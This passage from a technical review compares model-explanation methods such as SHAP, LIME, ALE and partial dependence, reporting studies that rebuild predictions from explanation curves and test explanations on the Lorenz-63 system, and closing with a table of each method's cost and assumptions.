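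The definition has limited implications for practice because it allows every function of a given type, including ones that no training procedure would produce, and because it concerns only one explanation of one case. A SHAP plot combines hundreds of explanations, so it can reveal a parabola even when no single SHAP value would be informative. Günther and colleagues still have good reason to doubt that one explanation of one decision, without information about the model's simplicity or stability, can satisfy a legal right to an explanation such as the one in the EU's AI Act.

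### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

If an explanation describes a model well, we should be able to use it to predict the model's outputs. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, used this idea to test explanation methods. They took one curve per input from each method and, for each new case, added up the values read from the curves. To get a curve from SHAP, they sorted the cases by an input's value, divided them into 20 groups and averaged that input's SHAP values in each group. For LIME, they first multiplied each coefficient by the input's distance from its average. They then calculated how much of the variance in the model's predictions the sums reproduced.

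The study used 13 real datasets, nine synthetic designs and four types of model, with 20 random splits into training and test data. The first column of results below uses the curves unchanged. For the second, Selbæk and Hammer rescaled each curve to best fit the model's predictions.

| Method | R² on real data | R² after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
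| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

Shuffling the values along each curve pushed every score below zero, so the test responds to the curves' shapes. SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets. On the five synthetic designs with independent inputs, partial dependence beat SHAP every time, but only by 0.005 on average. This agrees with theory, because the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive approximation when inputs are independent.

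The ranking on real data is a poor guide for checking linearity. When f = x1·x3 and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8, the SHAP curves are parabolas whose sum reproduces 92% of the variance in the predictions, while the partial dependence curves are flat and reproduce none of it. The model has no curvature in either input, so the SHAP curves misrepresent its shape despite their better score. They score well because they absorb the interaction, as an additive surrogate does when inputs are correlated.

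LIME scores low partly because its coefficients are too small. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to the penalty that shrinks them, which fits the large improvement after rescaling. Converting slopes to contributions can also make the contributions too large. For f = x2², a very narrow kernel gives the correct slope, 2·x2, but multiplying it by x2 gives 2·x2², which is twice the real curve. After centring, this predictor has an R² of 0, even though every slope is correct.

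The differences between methods also shrink in other comparisons. Even without an explanation method, the average prediction at each value of an input reached an R² of 0.78 after rescaling. When Selbæk and Hammer used the curves to predict real outcomes, SHAP's curves had an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.917 for the original models and 0.883 for a linear model trained directly on the inputs. The linear model did better than the curves from ALE and LIME.

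### Slopes and contributions in a known system

Higgs and colleagues tested explanations on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simplified, chaotic flow of air. They trained a neural network to predict the system's three variables a short time ahead, and its predictions were almost perfect (R² = 0.9999). They could then use the known equations to calculate what each explanation should be if the network had learned the system exactly.

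They calculated three reference values: the slope of the future state with respect to each variable, that slope multiplied by the variable's current value, and the slope accumulated along a path from a reference state. The first measures sensitivity, or how much a small change in the variable matters, and the other two measure contributions. They compared seven explanation methods with each reference value at 500 points.

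With one exception, the sizes of a method's scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference of the same kind. Their correlation with a reference of another kind was only 0.19 to 0.33. The directions agreed better, matching in 90% to 100% of comparisons with the same kind of reference and 65% to 76% with another kind. A SHAP value can therefore estimate a contribution well but a slope badly in the same network. The two quantities can differ, as in the three-input example, where x2 has a contribution of 0 and a slope of 2.

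The network's explanations tended to match the physics worst in the calm regions where its forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues suggest that errors grow slowly in these regions, so a network can forecast well without having learned the right slopes. A poor match could therefore result from what the network learned rather than from the explanation method. The study covers only one small network with three inputs.

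### The methods side by side

The query counts below assume the sample sizes in the earlier examples. For SHAP, the counts follow Bilodeau and colleagues, who used 500 combinations of inputs and 100 reference cases for tabular data, which requires about 50,000 predictions per explained case. For LIME, Bilodeau and colleagues used 100 samples per case, and Selbæk and Hammer used 1,000.

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Cost | Main assumption | Separates curvature from interaction? |
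|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and additive surrogates | How much of the model can a line, or a sum of curves, reproduce? | Logged data or queries | A few thousand predictions | Independent inputs, flexible enough curves | Yes, under these assumptions |
| Correlation ratio and squared correlation | Does the average prediction bend as the input changes? | Logged data | No new queries | Independent inputs | Measures curvature only |
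| General dependence measures, such as HSIC | Is the prediction related to the input in any way? | Logged data | No new queries | Enough cases to detect weak dependence | No |
| ICE curves | How does each case's prediction change across the input's range? | Queries | 4,000 per input | Altered cases are realistic | Yes |
| Partial dependence | How does the average prediction change across that range? | Queries | 4,000 per input | Altered cases are realistic | No |
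| ALE | What do the average effects of small changes add up to? | Queries and realistic cases | 2 per case for each input | Independent inputs or an additive model | Only with the individual changes, and only if inputs are independent |
| Second and mixed differences | Does the slope change near this case, and with which input? | Queries | 231 per case for 20 inputs | A suitable step size | Yes |
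| Morris's elementary effects | Which inputs matter, and do their slopes vary? | Queries | 210 for 20 inputs | Inputs on a common scale | No |
| Midpoint check | Is the model nearly linear between most pairs of cases? | Queries | 177 in total | Midpoints are realistic | No |
| Mandel and Barnett's test | Would the same training produce this much curvature from a linear effect? | Training data and procedure | Several hundred new networks | The tested input has no interactions | Tests curvature only |
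| Interaction Difference Test | Does the input interact with any other? | Queries | 250,000 for 500 cases | Correlations don't hide the interaction | Tests interaction only |
| SHAP | How much did each input contribute to this prediction? | Queries and reference cases | About 50,000 per case | A meaningful reference distribution | Not for one case; plots of many cases can if inputs are independent |
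| LIME | Which line fits the model best around this case? | Queries | 100 to 1,000 per case | A suitable kernel width | Not for one case; comparing coefficients across cases can |
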